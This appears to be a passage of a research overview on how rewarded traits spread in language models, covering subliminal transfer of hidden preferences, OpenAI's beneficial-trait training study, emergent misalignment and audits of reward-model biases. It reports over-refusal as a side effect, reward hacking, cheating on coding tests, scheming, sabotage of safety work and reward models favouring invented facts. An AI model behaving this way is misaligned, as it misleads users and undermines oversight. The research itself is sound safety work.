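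Searching the examples for the unwanted behaviour, as OpenAI did when it filtered out creature words, may not stop a trait from spreading, because a trait can sometimes pass through data that contain no visible trace of it. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. In the standard demonstration, which *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it generate lists of three-digit numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those lists and check whether it has become more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. But when *Subliminal Steering* repeated this set-up with four models, the preference transferred meaningfully in only one.

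A judge model can pass on a preference to a student model just by labelling the student's outputs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student write five number lists for each prompt. A judge instructed to love a particular animal then labelled the best and worst list, and the student trained on those pairs. The student's preference moved towards the judge's animal relative to a control. In some cases the shift grew when they repeated the process with new lists from the trained student. However, the effect was weakest for pandas and did not show up consistently on every measure.

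A trait can also outlast the stage of training that produced it. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents to reach one object and then trained them to reach a different one. After the second stage, the agents were still drawn to features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. If language models behave similarly, removing a reward does not undo what the model already learned from it.

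### A judge's preference can spread through meaningless text

The examples so far involve either a visible habit or data prepared before training. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's hidden preference could pass to a student during ordinary GRPO, which trains the student only on its own outputs and one score for each. The student wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers such as 3.72. The judge was usually the student's starting model with an added preference for one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list, a measure of how likely it would have been to write the list itself.

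GRPO changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. To isolate the animal preference, Kim and Choi ran the training in pairs. Both runs began with the same weights and prompts, but the judge preferred, for example, elephants in one and tigers in the other. After 80 updates, they measured the log-ratio of the student's probabilities for "elephant" and "tiger" in answers to questions about its favourite animal. The transfer score $S$ is half the difference between the two runs' changes in this log-ratio.

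The full design had 48 cells: two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference (an instruction or fine-tuning), two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi dropped two cells because the student produced too few valid lists. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so on average about one in twenty such findings would be false. All 17 shifts were towards the judge's animal. Six came from number lists, which can't contain any letters of an animal's name.

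The shifts were small. A score of $S = 0.035$, fairly typical of the established cells, means the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs between the paired runs by a factor of about 1.07. If one run gave the two names equal probability, the other would favour the judge's animal by 51.7% to 48.3%.

#### The four stages

Kim and Choi explain the pattern with the first-order equation. The paired runs start from the same policy, so at the first update most of what they share cancels, and what remains is

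$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d_i \, k_i$$

Here $d_i$ is half the difference between the two judges' advantages for list $i$, and $k_i$ is the earlier inner product with the elephant-tiger log-ratio in place of another response. $k_i$ measures how much raising the probability of list $i$ also raises "elephant" relative to "tiger". Transfer begins if the lists that the elephant judge favours tend to have a high $k_i$. Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and transfer can fail at any of them.

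*Emission* means that the judge's animal affects its scores for meaningless lists. Emission occurred in 45 of the 46 cells. For syllables, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, each animal shifted the judge's preference for larger or smaller numbers. Much of this came simply from the animal's name being in the judge's instructions, since replacing "You love" with "You hate" left most of the number preferences in place. Strong emission did not reliably lead to strong transfer.

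At the *absorption* stage, those scores have to favour lists that move the student in the right direction. Kim and Choi measured this as the correlation between $d$ and $k$ before training. In 35 cells where they could average over eight versions of each judge, this correlation predicted transfer moderately well ($r = 0.49$). High absorption was not sufficient by itself, because the cell with the highest absorption, a Llama student writing numbers for the shrew and cuttlefish judges, showed no established transfer.

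In the *transfer* stage, these pushes accumulate over 80 updates. Each run now samples from its own changing policy, so the relation between $d$ and $k$ can appear, vanish or reverse during training. The gradient from the start of training therefore goes out of date, and it could not predict how individual pairs of runs would turn out. When Kim and Choi recalculated the gradient at saved checkpoints and used the actual changes in the weights, the first-order equation gave the correct sign for 59 of 60 intervals, which shows that it works well over short stretches of training.

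The last stage is *behaviour*, where the shift has to reach an answer that a user would see. Kim and Choi tested sampled answers in twelve cells and found a change in only two, each by less than one percentage point, and neither result survived correction for the number of tests. One reason a shift may not reach the answers is that it can affect one written form of a name but not another. In the sloth-lemur cell for Llama, instructed judges and numbers, $S$ was twice as large as in the corresponding warbler-slug cell, but only the warbler-slug shift reached the capitalised singular, the form the student uses when it answers directly.

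#### Removing the difference between the judges

Kim and Choi tested whether the judges' preferences caused the transfer. They had both judges score every list, split each run's reward into the average of the two scores and the remainder, and trained on the average alone. This removed the transfer in the two cells they tested, where $S$ fell by 0.107 and 0.084. The policy still moved as far as before, and its lists stayed valid.

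That outcome was close to guaranteed, because two paired runs that receive the same reward have no systematic reason to differ. The experiment is still a useful check that the measured shift did not come from a flaw in the pairing. It also shows that the responsible signal was small, since the part removed made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. GRPO standardises scores within each group, so a small but consistent difference in how two judges rank the answers can still affect training. In a separate test, replacing the scores with their ranks left transfer intact in both cells, which suggests that the order of the answers was enough to transmit the preference.

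#### Judges built on other models

Transfer depended heavily on the choice of judge. When the judge came from the other model family, its animal still affected its scores in 45 of the 46 cells, but Kim and Choi did not establish transfer in any of them. They also did not establish it in 16 combinations with larger, eight-billion-parameter judges, some from the student's own family. On the same lists, the preferences of these other judges correlated at most 0.12 with those of the student's own model. They favoured different lists, which did not move the student towards the animal.

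Failing to detect transfer doesn't prove that none occurred. Still, the effect pooled over all cells was clearly larger when the student's own model was the judge, so the difference is probably real. A judge from another family may not fully prevent transfer when both models respond to the same surface cue. With Qwen students and syllable lists, judges from the other family still favoured letters from their animal's name. The student tended to move further in the cells where those scores aligned better with it.

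Developers often build a reward model from the same base model as the policy, which is the riskier arrangement in these experiments. But most don't score an answer by its log-probability. A judge that reads an answer and writes a rating from 1 to 10 may reveal much less of its incidental preferences, and Kim and Choi's main experiments don't cover that case. The goblin habit can also be explained without such a hidden channel, because the Nerdy reward favoured answers that openly mentioned the creatures.

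#### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges whose instructions expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with a judge that loved the opposite: being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only syllables or numbers. With 40 pairs of runs in each of twelve cells, they established transfer in seven cells at some point in training and in six at the end. The table gives the effect sizes after 80 updates, with an asterisk on the established ones:

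| Student and type of list | Rude or polite | Harsh or gentle | Persuasive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, syllables | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.51* |
| Qwen, syllables | +0.20 | +0.95* | +0.42* |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57* | +0.62* | −0.41* |

These effect sizes compare the average shift with its variation between pairs of runs, so a large value means a consistent shift, not necessarily a large one. In the cell with a value of 0.95, the student's implied choice between describing itself as "harsh" or "gentle" moved by less than one percentage point. The two established negative values are shifts away from the judge's disposition. The Qwen student that wrote numbers for a judge with a preference for rudeness was slightly more likely to call itself polite than its paired run was. A judge's hidden preference can therefore change a student without making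 it resemble the judge.

The questions were also about how the student describes itself, such as what style it uses when it replies. Kim and Choi did not show that any student became ruder to users. Their students had only one to two billion parameters, and nobody has yet published the same test on a model as large as those companies deploy. The experiment matters for leakage mainly as an extreme case of the first-order account, since training on number lists measurably changed the odds of unrelated words in unrelated answers. A visible trait that a bonus rewards directly gives training a much stronger signal to spread.

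## How far does a rewarded trait spread when the spread is measured?

OpenAI's goblin report lacked a comparison run without the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI released in June 2026, compares a model rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and fairness with a baseline trained without those rewards. Both models had the same starting point and were trained with the same amount of computing power.

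In this case the researchers wanted the traits to spread, because developers can't train a model for every situation it will meet. Such spread counts as leakage even when developers want it.

### Fifteen traits in 5% of the training data

The researchers chose fifteen traits. *Truthfulness* means making the strongest claim the evidence supports, and no stronger. *Metacognitive transparency* means showing assumptions and uncertainty so that a person can check them, and *corrigibility* means accepting correction or shutdown. Others concern risk, the protection of people with less power, and standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A few are closer to working habits, such as "dense usefulness", or fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer.

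A language model wrote each training conversation from descriptions of a trait and one of twelve domains, which included health, law, education, creative writing, games and national security. Each conversation came with a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should do and avoid. In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and asks whether a trial the model cited earlier is real. The rubric favours an answer that clearly retracts the claim and doesn't invent another citation. In another, a director wants brighter status lights on a fleet of 620 robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The rubric favours the least risky workable plan over a firmware update for the whole fleet.

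These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture, and the baseline trained on that mixture alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.406 on average and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. This test covered seven of the fifteen traits, and all seven improved. Corrigibility, the baseline's weakest trait, rose from 0.264 to 0.468.

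### Gains on tests built for other purposes

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran both models on 53 evaluations from outside their dataset, covering areas such as deception, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, harmful advice and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the mean gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 evaluations showed a significant gain and three a significant loss. A study of leakage needs to describe unplanned losses, but the researchers don't name these three evaluations or report how large the losses were.

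The gain was 20.1 points in the kind of conversation used for training, so the average gain elsewhere was about 45% as large. This ratio is only a rough guide to the spread, because the evaluations use different scales and some scores were already near the maximum. The reported error bars cover chance differences between test samples but not between training runs. If one run of the same recipe happened to produce a more honest model than another, many scores would rise together.

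Three further runs helped to narrow down the cause:

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward favoured | Tests | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | The traits | 53 independent evaluations | 44 better (30 significantly), 3 significantly worse |
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | 19 non-health evaluations | 17 better (14 significantly), 1 significantly worse |
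| All except health and science | The traits | Health and mental-health evaluations | Similar gains, no separate count |
| All twelve domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | 10 representative evaluations | No significant gain |

The health-only run is the clearest test of spread between subjects. Scores on non-health evaluations rose by an average of 11.3 points. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The score on a test of general misalignment improved by 3.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

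The coding result may depend on how researchers measure cheating. In a separate test of whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour, the model trained on all twelve domains misbehaved in 47.3% of impossible coding tasks, only slightly less than the baseline's 49.7%. In the same test, scheming fell much more, from 68.0% to 39.4%, as did deceptive tool use, from 91.3% to 67.8%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the model trained without health or science improved across ten health and mental-health evaluations, but they don't say how many of the ten improvements were significant. The model trained on all twelve domains did better on nine of ten such evaluations, seven of them significantly. Those counts can't show transfer between subjects, because that model was trained on health conversations.

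The run with a general helpfulness reward is the most relevant to trait bonuses. It used the same conversations as the main run and changed only what the reward favoured. None of the ten evaluations improved significantly, whereas the trait rewards produced significant gains on seven. This is good evidence that the trait rewards caused the spread, rather than the conversations alone.

The health-only run has no such control, so its gains could come partly from the extra health conversations. In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that models with a lot of health data do especially well on tests of alignment and safety, and they call the transfer from health to other subjects "initially surprising".

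Another possible explanation is that the model recognised tests and behaved better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. That implies a mean gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Differences in what the evaluations measure could also explain the gap, but the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

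### A side effect that spread completely

The trait-trained model also refused more requests. The researchers had designed the conversations so that a blanket refusal would not be a good answer, so refusing was at most a side effect of what they wanted. They used a model to classify answers as refusals, and their figures make it possible to calculate a leakage ratio from a real baseline:

| Conversations | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained model | Change in log-odds |
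|---|---|---|---|
| New trait conversations, mean of seven traits | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.59 |
| Everyday chat | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.60 |

The ratio is about 1, so the extra tendency to refuse was about as strong in ordinary chat as in the kind of conversation that earned the reward. The estimate weights the seven traits equally and is sensitive to rounding in the rates. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the increase in ordinary chat meaningful but stress that it was much smaller than the rise across their alignment evaluations, from 13.2% to 23.9%. In log-odds, though, that rise is 0.73, not much more than the 0.60 increase in ordinary chat.

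Refusals don't account for most of the improvement. Among pairs of answers in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with a mean gain of 0.110. The mean gain was 0.199 on the seven evaluations that tested the trained traits themselves and 0.061 on the other 13. For scheming and for deception in the chain of thought, the difference was practically zero once refusals were excluded.

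We know the refusal rate because the researchers chose to measure it. The 53 evaluations measure honesty, safety and helpfulness, so nearly all of them would miss a new verbal habit. The trait rewards could have tripled the use of some phrase without changing the published results. OpenAI also ran the study on its own models, partly with internal evaluations, so outsiders can't repeat all of it.

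### The same kind of spread in a harmful direction

The effects of training on bad behaviour can spread too. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. According to Nature Asia's summary of their article, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model, and in one answer said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and measured increases of 23.1 points in deception and 13.4 points on a general alignment benchmark.

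Those models learned by imitating examples, but reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one domain at a time, such as legal advice or car maintenance. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned. The control used a grader that rewarded correct answers. Because a score carries far less information than a worked example, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already contained some representation of general misbehaviour, which even a narrow reward could strengthen.

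The results for reward hacking are less consistent. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave a model factual information about reward hacks and then trained it on tasks it could cheat on. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Reward hacking can therefore spread to related behaviour without making the model broadly misaligned.

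### The persona hypothesis

Gradient sharing explains how a reward can affect other prompts, but it doesn't predict which behaviours will change together. The *persona hypothesis*, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), does. According to this hypothesis, a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters by learning to predict their text. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one can ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training makes the Assistant more like that character, so it also picks up the character's other habits.

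Training on a narrow example could have broad effects, much as new evidence updates a probability. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being careful and 1% to it being reckless. If a careful character recommends a dangerous dose in one answer in 1,000 and a reckless one does so in one in ten, a single such answer multiplies the odds that the Assistant is reckless by 100, making the two characters about equally likely. A reckless character would also give bad advice about cars and contracts, so that advice could become more likely too. These numbers are invented, and training adjusts weights instead of performing this calculation.

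If the hypothesis explains the goblins, the Nerdy reward strengthened a whimsical character who makes such jokes in any setting, and whimsy should have spread in other forms too. OpenAI did find trolls, ogres and pigeons alongside the goblins, but words for related creatures might also spread together because the network represents them similarly.

The strongest direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice, then raised or lowered each one's activity. The most influential was a feature they named "toxic persona", which in ordinary text responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed the misalignment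 in the fine-tuned models. Some o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" persona.

Marks and colleagues also point to experiments in which training on the same insecure code no longer caused broad misalignment when the user's prompt explicitly requested such code. The persona hypothesis predicts this, since writing insecure code on request is ordinary obedience. Gradient sharing is also consistent with it, because a different prompt gives a different gradient, but researchers could not have used gradient sharing to predict the result.

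### Rival explanations

Narrow training may instead damage good behaviour without selecting a bad character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes roughly this view, arguing that training on insecure code erodes the internal structures that a model's alignment depends on. In tests on open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models with stronger initial alignment deteriorated more (r = −0.60). Erosion would produce that pattern, but so would the fact that a better-aligned model has more room to get worse.

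Two results from Wang and colleagues suggest that erosion doesn't fully explain the misalignment. They repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had no safety training to lose. (It had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and that training could have eroded.) They also trained GPT-4o on correct answers in the same domains, and it did not become misaligned, so the amount of training can't be the only cause. However, a few steps of training on harmless text written by people made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned, which looks more like damage than a new character.

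Erosion might explain why a model trained on bad medical advice starts to lie elsewhere, but it doesn't easily explain the beneficial-trait study, in which a model rewarded for good behaviour in health conversations cheated less at coding.

The claim that one character acts everywhere also has problems. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, its rate of misaligned answers depended on context. The rate was highest with templates that resembled code and rose more moderately with a note about a Python programmer. The hypothesis could still hold if context helps select the character, which is plausible, but the more the character varies with the prompt, the less useful the hypothesis is for predicting answers to untested prompts.

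The spread also seems to involve more than one character. Several of the ten most influential features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm rather than malice. Raising the toxic-persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any trained model.

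If a general character governed behaviour, models that do well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. Randomly shuffled scores almost always gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is real but weak. If every evaluation depended equally on one common factor and otherwise varied independently, that factor would explain roughly 11% of the differences between models. The average correlation fell to 0.063 after the researchers controlled for general ability. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly with each other.

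Some correlations were much higher than the average. For example, the combined score for the beneficial traits had a correlation of 0.84 with DeceptionBench, an outside test of deception. One reward could also improve many behaviours at once even if those behaviours correlate weakly across finished models, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. With only 13 models, random error would weaken the correlations too. Still, the low average correlation is evidence against the idea that a single good-or-bad character determines the results of every evaluation.

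The evidence fits better with several tendencies, such as honesty or recklessness, that many tasks share and that context can strengthen or weaken. Jagadeesh and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that tests of deception, cheating and truthfulness may all depend partly on a common tendency to be honest. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, though sympathetic to the persona view, describes the evidence as "suggestive rather than decisive".

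### Why blocking leakage could block useful generalisation

Training GPT-4o on bad medical advice made it misaligned on unrelated questions, and rewarding a model for good behaviour in health conversations improved its behaviour on unrelated tests. The simplest explanation is that both kinds of training act on the same tendencies. Nobody has shown this directly in a single model, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues supports it. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice. Afterwards, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

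The spread of a useful trait may also protect a model against the spread of harmful ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues used bad medical advice to fine-tune both their trait-trained model and a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Scores on the HealthBench medical test fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. On the general misalignment test, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the other model's by 0.36. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

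If wanted and unwanted changes spread through the same mechanism, a limit on all change outside the intended condition would restrict both, and could restrict the wanted changes more. Suppose the coding score in the health-only run is the share of answers that don't cheat. Raising that share from 13.6% to 40% requires a KL divergence from the baseline of at least 0.21 nats on those prompts, while raising refusals in everyday chat from 1.5% to 2.7% requires at least 0.004. A limit of 0.05 nats would rule out the improvement in coding honesty but would not prevent the extra refusals. Developers could instead limit particular behaviours, such as refusals or the use of creature words, but those limits would miss any behaviour that nobody had thought to list.

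## How can a reward model's unintended preferences be found before training?

OpenAI discovered that its Nerdy reward favoured mentions of goblins only after released models had started making them. Developers can look for such preferences earlier by testing the reward model on its own, which takes far less compute than training a language model. These tests can find stand-in errors but not leakage, because leakage happens in the policy.

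### Counterfactual pairs

A *counterfactual pair* is two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. Researchers usually make the pair by asking a language model to add the attribute to an existing response and change nothing else. The reward model then scores both versions.

Two numbers summarise the results. The *mean score uplift* is the average difference between the two scores:

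$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ r(x_i, y_i^{\text{with}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{without}}) \right]$$

The *win rate* is the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute scores higher, with ties counted as half. Here are five invented pairs in which the rewrite adds a goblin:

| Prompt | Score without goblin | Score with goblin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an oven | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
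| Explain a bug in some code | 1.5 | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| Summarise a novel | 3.1 | 3.2 | +0.1 |
| Plan a garden | 0.8 | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| Write to a bereaved friend | 2.6 | 0.6 | −2.0 |

The win rate is 80%, but the uplift is −0.2. The reward encourages goblins on four of the five prompts, though the uplift alone might suggest that it discourages them. Because the formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately, the extra 0.3 on the oven prompt would multiply the odds of a goblin there by about 20 with $\beta = 0.1$. An audit should therefore report both numbers, preferably for each type of prompt.

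A rewrite that changes two attributes at once can make an audit report a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 for every word and nothing for mentioning goblins. If a rewrite adds a twelve-word remark about goblins, the score rises by 0.24, which looks like a bias toward goblins. A control rewrite that adds twelve words about something else would raise the score by the same amount, showing that the increase came from length.

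Real rewrites can also change more than the trait being tested. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample pair for testing whether reward models favour long answers. The short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and uses more technical words. If a reward model scored the long answer higher, the cause could be its length, its detail or its jargon.

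A language model that rewrites an answer to add an attribute can also make other changes, such as tidying the prose. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 to the score for tidier prose and 0.1 for mentioning a goblin. The rewrite then scores 0.6 higher than the original, mostly because of the tidying. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this error with a method called RATE, in which a language model rewrites the answer to add the attribute, then rewrites the result to remove it. They compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both have been tidied, so the difference is 0.1. However, RATE can't separate an attribute from changes that nearly always come with it, such as the extra detail in a longer answer.

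### Sorting existing answers

Another method takes less work because it requires no rewrites. Developers take several answers to the same task, group them by whether they contain a feature, and compare the groups' average scores. OpenAI got its 76.2% figure for creature words from this kind of comparison.

Answers with the feature may also differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose a reward model gives playful answers 2 points and plain ones 1. Half the answers are playful, and goblins appear in 10% of the playful answers and 1% of the plain ones. About 91% of the answers with goblins are playful, compared with 48% of those without, so answers with goblins score 0.43 points higher on average, even though mentioning goblins earns no points.

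*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes this comparison as a natural definition of bias but does not use it, partly because some attributes are too rare to sample. Its advantage over rewriting is that it uses answers a model actually wrote. The comparison works best as a first screen for suspicious features, which counterfactual pairs can then test properly.

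### Automated search

Someone has to suspect goblins before either method can find them. Wang and colleagues use language models to propose the suspects instead.

The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for TikTok ideas or questions about political figures. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward models, so that it is less likely to repeat biases it has read about in them.

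Wang and colleagues then test each attribute on counterfactual pairs. They count an attribute as a bias if the reward model scores the version with it higher on average and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses that version less than half the time. They keep the most promising attributes, ask a language model for four variations on each, and test those too. The search runs for five rounds.

A search this broad will produce false alarms. If 320 harmless attributes were each tested once at the 5% level, about 16 would be flagged by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the flagged attributes on new prompts, with a stricter threshold and rewriters from three companies. They also removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand before a final test on more new prompts.

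The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that at the time led RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how reliably reward models pick the better response. It produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In the final test, 10 of the 17 candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

#### Extra spaces and invented facts

The oddest finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search reached this attribute in several steps:

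| Round | Attribute | Uplift from the reward model | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search started with a single typo in one sampled answer. The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so the search would have missed the spacing if it had dropped every attribute with a negative uplift.

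More worryingly, for questions about events that never happened, the search produced the hypothesis that the reward model favoured short, unsourced quotations from officials. In one example, the model originally answered that it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite added a denial from a made-up editor. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader attribute themselves, covering any specific and subtly false details about the event. Its uplift was 2.52, which in the Bradley-Terry model means a 93% chance that a rater prefers the invented details. The judge chose them in only 15.6% of comparisons.

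The bias toward invented facts would probably matter much more in training than the bias toward triple spaces. None of the sampled answers on the topic had triple spaces. With $\beta = 0.1$, an uplift of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 60, but if triple spacing starts out in one answer in a billion, it will still occur in only about 60 in a billion. Language models already invent facts quite often, so training has many more chances to reinforce that behavior.

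#### What the search can miss

Wang and colleagues compared repeated refinement with *best-of-N search*, which generates all the candidates in a single round and keeps the best. Each version tested 320 attributes. Five rounds with four variations per attribute worked best, followed by three rounds with eight, and then the single round. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is suggestive at most.

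They also tested whether the first step could recover a planted bias. They added random noise to the reward, along with a bonus for openings such as "Sure", for section headers or for lists. The language model could still propose the right attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did worst when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the attribute. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. A habit such as mentioning goblins, which might appear in one ordinary answer in a thousand, would rarely be in the samples, so it could emerge only as a variation on something else.

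The search also misses bad habits that both the judge and the reward model favour, because it counts a preference as a bias only when the two disagree. Flattery is a plausible example. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial language models as judges, the models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

The search requires only prompts and scores, not the reward model's weights. Because it tests one topic at a time, it can find preferences that a general test would miss. For example, Skywork-V2-8B had a strong preference for lists on requests for how-to guides, but none on a broad mixture of prompts.

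### Explaining individual scores

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to read two answers with different scores and name specific behaviours that might explain the gap. To test each behaviour, another model adds it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score. The researchers then train the first model further to give more explanations like the ones that passed both tests.

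The test covered three trained explainers on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of answers for each and three explanations per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. Training improved the results unevenly, and more than half of the trained explainers' explanations still failed at least one test, so a single explanation is only a lead to investigate.

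Patterns across many explanations are more useful. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's details back to them, and a more assertive tone. They illustrated the last by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

The sixth preference was for precise statements of uncertainty, such as adding that one is 80–90% confident. This may be a false alarm, because a confidence range makes an answer better if the evidence supports the range, and worse only if the model made it up. The add-and-remove test shows only that the range affects the score. He et al. used another language model to help decide which effects were unrelated to quality.

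Like the search by Wang and colleagues, RewardExplainer needs no list of suspected biases and no access to the reward model's weights. It does need scored pairs and the computing power to train an explainer. Once trained, the explainer can suggest reasons for a new pair's scores without another round of rewrites.

### Finding patterns in the preference data

Developers can also search preference pairs for possible sources of unintended preferences before training a reward model on them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose surface patterns and write each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might be "contains more than five list items". The code can check an entire dataset with little compute and gives the same result every time. They keep a pattern only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again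 in a held-out part.

A model may not use every pattern that is associated with a label in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava demonstrated this with classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They found ten patterns in the training data, then edited each pattern out of examples to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten, and RoBERTa relied on six. The odds of the "contradiction" label were ten times as high in examples with one of the patterns, but that pattern did not affect either classifier enough to pass the test, so an audit of the data alone would have raised a false alarm.

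Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first half of UNMASK on RewardBench 2 because they had no reward model to test, so their results describe the benchmark and not any reward model's behaviour. In the safety questions, one type of apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161, and every response that contained it had the same label. A reward model could therefore get those questions right just by recognising the apology. Length, headers and other formatting predicted the labels in other parts of the benchmark. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. This could mean that the data have no such shortcuts, or that they have shortcuts UNMASK can't detect, such as a tone or style that can't be expressed in a line of code.

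#### From the data to the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in four reward models trained on the same Skywork dataset. They also examined 2,500 preference pairs sampled from that dataset. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

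One study made 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature and had three people judge every pair. The models it tested chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. This win rate doesn't measure how strongly the models preferred structure, so it doesn't show that they exaggerated the 65.5% preference in the data. That preference corresponds to a score lead of 0.64 in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that learned exactly that lead would choose the structured answer every time if two answers differed in nothing else.

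A fairer test compares the reward models with people who judged the same pairs. People also strongly preferred the structured versions, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. An audit without human judgments could have ranked list formatting as the worst of the five biases.

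The slight preference for jargon in the training data may explain part of this. The evidence is a correlation, though, and the answers with more jargon may also have been more accurate.

### Scoring every possible word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", rather than proposing candidates themselves. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

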